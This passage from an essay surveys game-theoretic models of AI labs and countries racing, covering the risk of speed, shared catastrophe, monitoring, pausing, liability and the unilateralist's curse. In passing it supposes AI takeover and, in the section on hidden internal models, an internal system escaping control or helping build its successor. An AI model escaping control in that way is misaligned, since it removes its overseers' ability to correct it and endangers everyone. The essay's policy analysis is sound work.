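Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with µ raised to 2, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take full precautions. If each team learns only its own capability, the risk of disaster is 33%, because a team that finds itself weak cuts safety to keep up. The risk rises to 42% if each team knows both capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

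This result depends a good deal on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models races in which a small lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In that model, revealing capabilities can lower the risk when rivals discover they are far apart, because they then compete less, or raise it when they discover they are close, because they compete harder.

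### What a month of delay is worth

Armstrong's teams choose how careful to be, but the model doesn't include time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies, or labs, that choose how fast to go. The paper tries to measure the two forces separately. The race covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

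Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends another 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. At full speed, capability research gets 50% and takeoff lasts 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a lab that slows down has far more of it later. Halving the capability research share to 25% therefore lengthens takeoff only to about 22 months.

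Gan writes the hazard at any moment as

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having models of the current capability in use, k is the danger of training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows, and speed is how fast capability is rising. Both h and k depend on how capable the models are. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows over time. A year of safety research at the assumed rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%.

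The cumulative hazard H is the total hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75%. Catastrophe here means a disastrous failure or loss of control that wipes out every lab's future value, but doesn't necessarily kill everyone.

A month of delay lowers H because labs reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it also raises H because they spend longer at each level, exposed to whatever danger remains. At full speed, the extra knowledge lowers H by about 0.11 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.03. Gan calls the net reduction, here 0.083 or 8.3%, the value of a month. A reduction of that size would take about two percentage points off the 75%.

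Suppose a common rule sets one speed for all three labs, chosen to maximize their total payoff. A month's delay then postpones that payoff, which reduces its value by 0.25% at a discount rate of 3% a year, but it doesn't change any lab's chance of winning the prize. The labs should therefore accept any month of delay that is worth more than 0.25%, and at full speed a month of delay is worth 33 times that.

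A lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together, and its rivals share the benefit without slowing down. It also risks losing the prize. In Gan's baseline, each lab has a business worth 1 if catastrophe doesn't happen, and the winner gets a further prize of 3. With three evenly matched labs, each can expect 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. Arriving a month late lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which reduces its expected value by 0.05, or 2.5%. Waiting takes off another 0.25%, for a total loss of 2.75%. Since the lab gets only a third of the value of a month, it slows down only if a month is worth more than three times that loss, or about 8.3%.

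The table shows what happens when one or both forces are missing.

| Forces at work | A month must be worth | Research share | Takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

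Three labs racing each other get through takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a risk of about 6%. The rule would have to be enforced because each lab would gain by speeding up while the others kept to it, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Spending only 0.06% of computing power on capability research is almost a pause. Labs can finish takeoff on so little only because their computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. Gan assumes that this growth continues, but investors seem unlikely to pay for it while research almost stops. A rule that delays the end of takeoff by at most a year seems more plausible. Under that rule, labs would spend 7.7% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 30 months, with a 47% risk.

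The common rule also reflects only the labs' interests. It leaves out the losses everyone else would suffer in a catastrophe and the gains to patients from earlier cures. Even so, the labs would slow down a surprising amount to protect their own future profits.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offered the figures "for the sake of example", just after saying it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe. The 75% is therefore the group's judgement, not a measurement, of the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed.

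The same example depends just as much on a fourth figure, the AI Futures Project's guess that the risk could fall to around 40% if outside experts assessed each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would achieve the same reduction, and uses this to calculate how quickly safety research lowers the hazard. The value of a month comes from that assumption, and everything else in the example depends on that value.

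Gan doesn't observe the strength of the prize either, but infers it from the assumption that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. Gan finds that a month is worth 8.3% at that speed. Impatience and the externality can account for only 0.75%, so Gan attributes the rest to the prize. This inference holds only if labs judge the danger accurately, because labs that underestimated it could race just as hard for a smaller prize.

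The fit fails if full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same 75% risk is then concentrated in fewer months, so each month is more dangerous and labs avoid more risk by moving faster. With a nine-month takeoff, the value of a month is highest when labs spend 16% on capability research, and falls if they go faster. A lab whose rivals spend 50% would then do better either by almost stopping or by going at full speed than by matching them, so no prize of any size can make 50% an equilibrium.

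That is a real weakness, because Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for this period. But short takeoffs are dangerous in the model if the prize keeps its baseline strength. Labs facing a nine-month takeoff then spend 95% on capability research, the most the model allows, and the risk is 77%. A shared rule would still stretch takeoff to 63 months and cut the risk to about 10%.

### Two forces that multiply

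The prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two orders in which the prize and the externality can be removed. The risk is 75% under racing and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the prize first lowers the risk to 12%, which closes 63 points, or 91% of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

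The order in which one removes the forces matters because their effects multiply. With impatience alone, a month of delay means a loss of 0.25%. The prize makes that loss eleven times as large, and the externality triples the result, since each lab gets only a third of the benefit of its own restraint. Adding only the externality to the common rule raises the risk by 6 points, and adding only the prize raises it by 27. Adding both raises it by 69. The extra 36 points come from the combination and are attributed to whichever force one removes first.

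The answer also depends on how dangerous AI is. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk at full speed, as a cautious lower-risk case. A month is then worth only 1.7%, and a common rule would bring the risk down to 3.8%. Removing the prize closes 69% of the gap if it is removed before the externality and 20% if it is removed after. The average is 44%, so the externality accounts for slightly more than half of the gap.

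If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, labs would race at that speed even with no prize for winning. At 10%, a month's delay is worth 0.63%, less than the 0.75% a lab would require to accept it even if speed had no effect on who won. The typical AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk from AI at 5%. A company that shared this view would have reason to race even without the prize, because most of the danger falls on others.

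Better safety research doesn't remove either force, and racing labs offset part of the benefit by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

The same happens if labs have to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%. Racing labs put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk is 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also limited their speed. They leave no computing power for customers because the model ignores their income during takeoff. Real companies need that income, so they would probably speed up less.

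### More competitors

Adding labs strengthens both forces, because each lab accounts for a smaller share of the total hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's model, two labs spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and run a 53% risk. Three labs spend 50% and run a 75% risk. Four spend 95%, the maximum in the model, and run an 81% risk.

These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. Gan also tries an assumption that seems more natural, that each extra lab adds its own danger. Individual labs may then slow down as their number grows, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what is at stake, but the total risk still rises with each lab added, from one lab up to five.

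Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In Gan's model each new lab brings its own computing power, whereas in this one the firms share a fixed pool of resources. As the number of firms grows, a larger share of the pool goes to speed, so the danger rises even though total resources do not.

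In the model, reaching AGI also has a positive expected value for the firm that does so when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but firms still race "because other firms are racing", Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The developer in the earlier example was in the same position when it chose −120 over −230.

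Limiting computing power could backfire in an industry of two or three companies but help in a crowded one. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are fewer firms than this critical number, they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, as the earlier two-developer games also suggest. A chief executive who calls for limits while racing may sincerely want them because they would benefit the company.

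Taken to its limit, this reasoning favours a monopoly. A single lab in Gan's model has no rival to beat and bears all the hazard its industry creates, so it would choose the pace that all labs would choose together. But neither model includes any harm from one company controlling the most powerful technology in the world. Mergers can reduce the danger of a race only by concentrating power, so that danger should be weighed too.

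### Publishing everything

Gan finds another way to remove both forces without merging the labs. Suppose every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all work from one shared frontier. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research also moves every lab forward together, so the time that lab saves shrinks in the same proportion as its share of the hazard, and the externality disappears. Labs then choose the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone setting their speed.

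Actual publication would fall well short of this. A lab that publishes three months late keeps a three-month head start, and a lab that does some of its research in secret again has a private reason to hurry. Published findings would also reach foreign companies, which Gan leaves out, as well as criminals and terrorists. The model includes only catastrophes that AI causes by failing or escaping control, so it can't be used to judge whether slower progress would make up for easier misuse.

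Gan's result differs from Armstrong's, in which openness made the race more dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of openness. Armstrong's teams learn how far ahead their rivals are but can't use their rivals' work, while Gan's labs share the work itself, which leaves no lead to defend. Knowing a rival's position can also help companies that are trying to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that restraint is harder to sustain when progress stays hidden for a while, because a company that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

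## Does a greater shared danger make rivals stop?

Researchers disagree about whether developers would slow down if AI became more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a catastrophe that hits everyone doesn't affect any rival's decision, so making it larger wouldn't deter them. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that enough danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which rivals can hold back together. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that can watch each other. The disagreement is mostly about what a rival will do if a developer waits.

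### A loss that falls on everyone

Tan models two rivals, such as the United States and China, that are both able to launch AGI. Whoever launches first pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and the leader gains V. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each side D. In the strictest version the follower gains nothing even from safe AI, so the two positions are worth

leading: πV − (1 − π)D − I

following: −(1 − π)D

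The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. A rival prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose launching costs 10, safe AI is worth 50, the chance that it is safe is 80%, and each side loses 200 in a catastrophe. Leading is then worth 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, while following, which carries the same risk of catastrophe, is worth −40. If each side would lose 1,000 instead, leading is worth −170 and following −200. The larger loss lowers both values by 160, so leading is still better by 30.

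Tan uses "suicide region" to mean the range of prizes at which a rival launches even though it expects to lose by doing so. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 200, the region covers prizes between 12.5 and 62.5. If the loss is 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5. A larger catastrophe therefore does not change the rivals' behaviour, but makes it harmful in more cases.

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive as long as the threat of retaliation also deters its enemy. The payoff from waiting is about zero, so starting a war becomes less attractive as its expected destruction grows. In the AI race, waiting doesn't provide this safety because the other side launches its AI anyway.

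The probability of a catastrophe still affects the decision to lead, even though its size cancels out. If the chance of safe AI fell from 80% to 40%, the prize would have to exceed 25 instead of 12.5 to make leading worthwhile, because the leader collects it only if the AI is safe. The two lines above also compare only leading now with following now, which leaves out any gain from waiting. In Tan's model, AI gets safer as research continues, so if one side's patience made the other patient too, both would face a smaller risk later.

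### A rival that might hold back

In a model by Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, both countries choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm c, which covers misuse and war between great powers as well as loss of control. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of developing AGI first.

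Accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline pays if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left-hand side is the value of a better chance of being first. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, that value is 20. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 20 and in a coordination game when c is above 20.

When a country's rival is already accelerating, a better chance of being first is still worth 20, but c no longer counts against accelerating because both countries will incur it anyway. Tan's cancellation effect therefore also occurs in this model. Greater danger can make joint restraint stable, but it never gives a country a reason to hold back while its rival accelerates.

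A slightly different example makes both results easier to follow. Two developers, X and Y, can each race or pace, which means deliberately slowing down so that safety work can keep up. If both pace, each gets 60. If at least one races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses D. Without a catastrophe, a lone racer gets 100 and the other developer gets 20, while two racers get 60 each on average. Their expected payoffs are as follows, with X's first.

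| | Y paces | Y races |
|---|---|---|
| **X paces** | 60, 60 | 16 − 0.2D, 80 − 0.2D |
| **X races** | 80 − 0.2D, 16 − 0.2D | 48 − 0.2D, 48 − 0.2D |

If Y races, X gets 48 − 0.2D by racing and 16 − 0.2D by pacing, so racing is better by 32 whatever D is. If Y paces, X gets 80 − 0.2D by racing and 60 by pacing, so racing is better by 20 − 0.2D. That advantage falls to zero when D reaches 100.

With D at 50, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each does better by racing whatever the other does. With D at 200, a developer whose rival paces gets 60 by pacing and only 40 by racing, so both pacing is an equilibrium. Both racing is also an equilibrium, because each developer then gets 8 and would get −24 if it alone switched to pacing. Both racing would still be an equilibrium if D were a million.

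However, a larger D reduces how much a developer needs to trust its rival. X should pace if the chance that Y will pace is higher than 32 / (12 + 0.2D).

| Cost of catastrophe to each (D) | Gain from racing if the rival paces | Gain from racing if the rival races | Pace if the rival's chance of pacing is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 32 | never |
| 200 | −20 | 32 | 62% |
| 1,000 | −180 | 32 | 15% |
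| 10,000 | −1,980 | 32 | 2% |

As Tan says, a developer that is certain its rival will race can ignore D. But if the catastrophe is bad enough, a developer that sees even a 2% chance of its rival pacing should pace too. The worse the catastrophe, the more certain a developer has to be that its rival will race before that becomes a reason to race.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will accelerate. Developers may well think this way. But a company that is racing today can still slow down next month, so an existing race suggests what rivals will do but doesn't prove it.

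The cancellation would also fail if two racers were more dangerous than one. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with one racer and 30% with two. If the rival races, racing too gains 26 − 0.1D compared with pacing, so once D exceeds 260, pacing is better whatever the rival does. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility but don't model it. It seems realistic for accidents, since two hurried projects offer more chances for something to go wrong. It is less convincing if the main danger is that someone will build a particular kind of system, because one project is then enough to cause the catastrophe.

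Other work on rivalry between countries also suggests that restraint is possible. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which a state does better to cooperate if it can trust its rival to do the same. In their view, the assumptions that make the United States want to win, such as a decisive military advantage for the winner, also imply that racing raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

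Ordinary returns from AI can also support restraint, though less so as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues examine a version in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn these returns until it does. If a country earns more by keeping to the baseline than by breaking away, restraint can survive even when c is too small to secure it alone. Suppose a better chance of being first is worth 20 and c is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, keeping to the baseline has to earn about 1.1 more per round than breaking away. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 10 more.

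### What two chief executives said at Davos

Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) summarizes a joint session with Hassabis and Amodei at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. Fudenberg and Koh recount that when Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that he would prefer a pause and that it would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

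Hassabis's answer fits a developer in the coordination game, who would rather pace than race if everyone else is pacing. But it would make equal sense in the prisoner's dilemma, as would Altman and Amodei's later calls for a joint slowdown. With D at 50, a general pause raises a developer's payoff from 38 to 60, so it makes sense to advocate one, even for a developer who would then break it to get 70.

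Amodei's remark about enforcement suggests a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer has reason to continue even if it knows its rivals have stopped. But enforcement would also matter in a coordination game if developers couldn't be sure that their rivals had stopped. We can't tell from a public statement which game a developer is in, because one that intends to cheat also gains from persuading others to stop.

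In July 2026, employees of several AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not yet ask any company to slow down.

### Stopping where a rival can see it

X and Y had to choose at the same time. The outcome can change if X can stop first and Y sees it. In the coordination game, where D is 200, Y then gets 60 for stopping and 40 for racing on, so Y stops too and X gets 60 instead of the 8 it would have got in a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, where D is 50, Y would race on for 70 and leave X with 6, so stopping first would be a mistake for X.

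Fudenberg and Koh study this question with a model of a race over time. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's, but it also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk depends only on the more advanced firm, and it disappears once both have stopped because the danger comes from developing new technology, not from using existing technology.

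A firm whose rival has just stopped will also stop if the hazard is at least as high as the rate at which further progress would raise its own profits. In one example, with time read in years, better technology raises profits at a rate of 0.3 a year, and pulling ahead of an equally advanced rival adds 0.5 through a bigger market share, for a total of 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and keeps rising. The firms may continue until it reaches 0.8, after about three and a half years, but they do not continue past that point in any equilibrium. By then, the probability that a disaster has occurred is 78%.

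If the two firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, which would take about one year and carry a 22% risk. Without such an agreement, they go further because each hopes to win extra market share.

More danger ends this race sooner. If the hazard had been 0.8 from the start, neither firm would have moved. This works because stopping is visible and permanent. At the threshold, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If firms could start again later, threats to resume might keep a race going beyond the threshold, although they might also help firms stop earlier.

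Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a variant with the opposite result, in which existing technology stays dangerous after everyone stops. A firm then stops only if the rate at which further progress would raise its profits is below the yearly rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard rises by 0.05 a year. A firm stops if its rate of profit growth from progress is below 0.25 when the hazard is 0.1, but only if that rate is below 0.1 when the hazard is 0.4. A greater hazard makes the firm less willing to stop because a firm that will probably lose everything anyway has little left to protect.

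### Slow news and little trust

In practice, a company might not learn for months that its rival has stopped. Until it does, it keeps advancing, takes customers from the rival and prolongs the danger for both. If the delay is long enough, stopping first isn't worthwhile, and it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a hazard of 1 a year, this happens only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Racing is so dangerous there that even a small chance that the rival will follow makes stopping first worthwhile. With shorter delays, each firm would still prefer to stop second, so both keep racing past the threshold, but only briefly if news arrives quickly.

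Those firms are certain that their rival is rational. Doubt about this is much more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops. The same example, with an average delay of two years, then has three zones of trust.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen between two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They always race until disaster |
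| 9% to 17% | They may stop together at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Racing until disaster becomes less and less likely as trust grows |

In the middle zone, a rational firm will stop at an agreed moment if it expects a rational rival to do the same, but it won't stop first in the hope that its rival will follow. Above 17%, it is willing to stop first if its rival would otherwise probably keep racing. When each firm is 50% likely to be rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

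The low thresholds are less reassuring than they look because they come from a hazard so high that racing on is close to suicide. If each of two firms is only 50% likely to be rational, there is a three-in-four chance that at least one isn't, and a single firm that never stops is enough to cause the disaster. Trust helps rational firms avoid a needless race with each other, but it doesn't stop a rival that will race regardless.

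Better monitoring can at first make matters worse. Suppose each firm is about 8% likely to be rational. If news takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive, rational firms can agree to stop together immediately. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, so they may stop.

An agreement to stop together fails when news travels at a middle speed, because cheating is then less risky than when news is slow. A firm can secretly keep going, wait for proof that its rival has stopped and then stop as well. If proof takes many years to arrive, the firm runs a great risk while it waits, so it does better to stop on the agreed date. If proof arrives sooner, the risk is smaller and the firm waits. But its rival reasons the same way, so neither stops. News must be faster still for a firm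 to stop first and expect a rational rival to follow before much harm is done.

Tan expects another problem with monitoring near the end of a race. While monitoring shows that a rival is years behind, the leader can take time to be careful. But a lagging country that learns its rival is about to launch may rush out an unsafe system of its own to avoid losing everything. Faster monitoring eventually solves the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but Tan's remains for as long as the loser gets nothing.

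### Keeping pace with safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, either firm can slow down, pause or speed up again at any time, rather than only race or stop for good. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparedness, advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is impossible while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If the more advanced firm goes beyond it, both are at risk, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up.

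Suppose that going at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 1 a year and lowers its rival's by 0.9. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by only 0.1 a year. Suppose also that the safety threshold moves at half of full speed, the discount rate is 15% and any firm beyond the threshold creates the same constant hazard. The paper's formulas then give the following results.

- **Low danger (hazard below 0.05 a year).** Racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't keep pacing. Pacing would give up half the growth they get from racing together, which is worth more to them than safety.
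- **Middle danger (0.05 to 0.5).** Both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone if its rival is determined to race.
- **High danger (above 0.5).** Pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in every situation no longer is. A leader gains by slowing to the speed of the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows down.

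The last result goes beyond the example with X and Y, in which racing remained an equilibrium at any level of danger. A firm with a lead can make everyone safer by holding back, even if its rival doesn't, because the danger depends on the most advanced system and the rival takes time to catch up. The leader gives up part of its lead in return for a period without risk. Its restraint reduces the danger it faces, so the cancellation effect doesn't apply to it.

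Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier. If the threshold moved at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, firms would give up less growth by following it, so a smaller hazard would be enough to make them willing to follow it. The boundaries would fall from 0.05 and 0.5 to 0.025 and 0.25, and a hazard of 0.3 would move from the middle zone to the high one.

Firms already past the threshold may not turn back, however. They would have to pause for a long time before safety caught up, and the danger would continue throughout the pause. Beyond a certain distance, they prefer to keep racing, even after a warning that would have persuaded them to slow down at the threshold.

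### Models that rivals can't see

Companies often have stronger systems internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival knows nothing about it. In their model, a system creates neither profit nor risk until the company deploys it. The delay allows a company to gain a secret lead, which makes restraint harder to sustain, but how much harder depends on the danger.

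Secrecy affects pacing only between the two boundaries. Below the lower one, firms can't sustain pacing even if the delay is short, and above the upper one, they can sustain it however long the delay is. Between them, pacing can survive a longer delay when the hazard is higher, because a secret lead is less tempting when racing is more dangerous. With the figures above, pacing survives a delay of up to about two and a half months if the hazard is 0.06 a year, eleven and a half months if it is 0.1, and two and a half years if it is 0.2.

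When firms cannot see each other's systems, it also remains an equilibrium for both to race, however great the danger. The cancellation effect applies here too. If two firms are equally advanced and one is certain to race, the other would fall behind by slowing down without making the most advanced system any less dangerous. A firm with a visible lead, by contrast, can use it to work on safety.

These results give companies a reason to reveal internal progress to one another, such as through outside evaluators who work inside each company. A company that can't hide a sprint gains less from attempting one, and its rivals have less reason to fear it. But the model assumes that hidden systems cause no harm until release, which is optimistic. An internal system that escaped or helped to build its successor could be dangerous long before a rival company learned of it, and that delay would then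 matter more than it does in the model.

### Changing what the winner gets

Tan doesn't expect voluntary pauses to work and proposes changing the payoffs instead, for example by making developers liable for launching unsafe AI. Since nobody could collect damages after human extinction, developers would hand over the money beforehand, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it if they launched without an independent safety certificate. Unlike the shared danger, this loss would fall on the leader alone, so it wouldn't cancel out when the leader weighs launching against stopping.

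Tan calculates that the liability should be twice D, because a catastrophe would cost each of the two rivals D. If D is 200, the liability is 400, and the leader would launch only if safe AI were worth at least 112.5, the point at which launching benefits the two rivals combined. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so he sees liability as most useful for disasters that people would survive.

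The deposit needn't be so large, though. Under Tan's formula, a developer loses it only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20% chance in the example. A deposit of 80 would deter the developer just as well if it were certain to lose the money for launching without a certificate. For X and Y, a certain penalty of just over 32 for racing would make pacing the better choice whatever the other did. These smaller sums would stop rivals from racing each other, but they wouldn't cover everyone else's losses.

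Another way is to share the gains from safe AI, as in the windfall pledges described earlier. In Tan's example, rivals would launch no earlier than is best for both if the follower received about 44% of those gains. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 200, the share would have to be nearly 49%, so a greater danger requires a more equal split.

Smaller shares can still help. If X and Y agreed that a lone racer would get 75 and the other 45, instead of 100 and 20, racing against a pacing rival would no longer be worthwhile at any positive D, so they would be in a coordination game even if the danger were small. Racing against a racing rival would still gain 12, so the agreement would make restraint possible but not guarantee it.

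Liability works only if an authority can make a developer pay, and prize-sharing works only if the winner keeps its promise to share. Both conditions are easier to imagine between companies in one country than between the United States and China, the rivals Tan mainly has in mind.

The disagreement over danger also leads to different expectations about a "warning shot", a serious AI disaster that humanity survives. Tan expects it to change little unless it leads governments to impose liability or prize-sharing. It might speed up the race, because each rival that believes itself safer than the other would have more reason to finish first. In the coordination game, the same disaster could persuade developers that D is 1,000 and not 200. They would then need only a 15% chance that their rival will pace, down from 62%, to pace themselves. If the disaster also made developers expect each other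 to slow down, it could move them from racing to pacing without any change in the law.

### Agreeing on the danger

That requires both developers to draw the same lesson from the disaster, and these models mostly assume they would. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same information and the same view of the risks, and note that different perceptions would change their choices. Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Racing to Ruin* that firms know the hazard at every level of technology, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is. Tan's basic model gives both rivals the same known chance of safe AI and the same known loss.

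Tan relaxes this in one respect by letting each rival believe that its own AI is safer. The danger then no longer cancels out, and gives each rival a reason to lead. If X thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%, leading gains X an extra tenth of D, which is 20 if D is 200 and 100 if D is 1,000. Two such rivals will therefore race harder if they fear a catastrophe more, because each wants to prevent the other from causing one.

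Disagreement about the size of the loss can be just as harmful. Suppose X correctly thinks that a catastrophe would cost each developer 200, while Y thinks it would cost 50. Y believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races whatever X does. If X knows this, it does better by 32 if it races than if it paces, even though it would have been willing to pace alongside a rival who shared its view.

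## Why do the most optimistic developers set the pace?

In the last example, Y underestimated the danger and raced, so X raced too, even though X had judged the danger correctly. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will underestimate the danger, even if all of them mean well and none is unusually careless.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody, and each relies on its own judgement of whether the step would do good. The step then happens if the most optimistic actor favours it, however many others oppose it. One of their historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who introduced a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done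 the same and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### One yes out of five

Suppose launching an AI system would be a mistake, with a true value of −1 on a scale where zero means no effect. Developers can't see this value, so each estimates it. Their estimates are right on average but have a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds fall between −2 and 0. A developer launches if its estimate is above zero.

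A single developer launches by mistake 16% of the time. If five developers judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one launches 58% of the time. With ten developers, at least one launches 82% of the time.

As a group, the five are very good judges, since the average of their estimates is above zero only about 1% of the time. But the highest estimate determines the outcome, and it is typically about +0.16.

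Adding developers causes many mistakes and prevents only a few missed opportunities. If the launch were a good idea, with a true value of +1, a single developer would launch 84% of the time, and all five would hold back only once in 10,000 times.

The same reasoning applies to speed. If each developer goes as fast as it thinks is safe, the frontier advances as fast as the most optimistic developer thinks is safe. The others then face a rival that is certain to race, and in most of the models above that is enough reason for them to race too. If five companies were racing, an observer might conclude that all five thought the pace was acceptable, even though only one did.

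AI development departs from this model because Bostrom and colleagues assume that the step has the same value whoever takes it, whereas developers often claim that they would be safer than their rivals. Tan treats this self-confidence as a case of the unilateralist's curse, but the two are distinct, though closely related, since a developer can overrate its own safety and still be extremely worried about AI in general.

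### Shared mistakes and joint decisions

Real developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, since the companies hire from the same pool of researchers, who read the same papers. The table shows what happens to the five developers if part of each one's error comes from a mistake common to them all. ("Half" means half of the variance.)

| Share of the error in common | At least one estimate is above zero | The average estimate is above zero |
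|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 1% |
| Half | 41% | 10% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, because five developers with identical opinions are no more likely to go wrong than one. But they also make the group's combined judgment less accurate. Consulting each other reduces the chance of a mistake from 58% to 1% if the developers' errors are independent, but only from 41% to 10% if half their error is shared.

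The curse also weakens if a launch needs more than one developer's agreement. With independent errors, at least two of the five favour the bad launch 18% of the time, and at least three favour it 3% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would almost eliminate mistaken launches, but it would also block 58% of launches whose true value was +1.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the same curse in reverse, where any one member of a group can block a joint action, and give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example. A joint pause in AI development has this weakness, because one company that carries on can spoil the pause for everyone. Suppose a pause would in fact be worth +1 and five well-meaning developers each estimate its value with the usual error. More than half the time, at least one of them will think the pause is a mistake and keep going. The developer most optimistic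 about AI can therefore start a race alone and prevent the others from ending it.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position become less willing to act alone. The most obvious way to follow it is to pool evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. That isn't always possible, because the evidence may be secret or dangerous to spread. People also often still disagree after they have heard everything.

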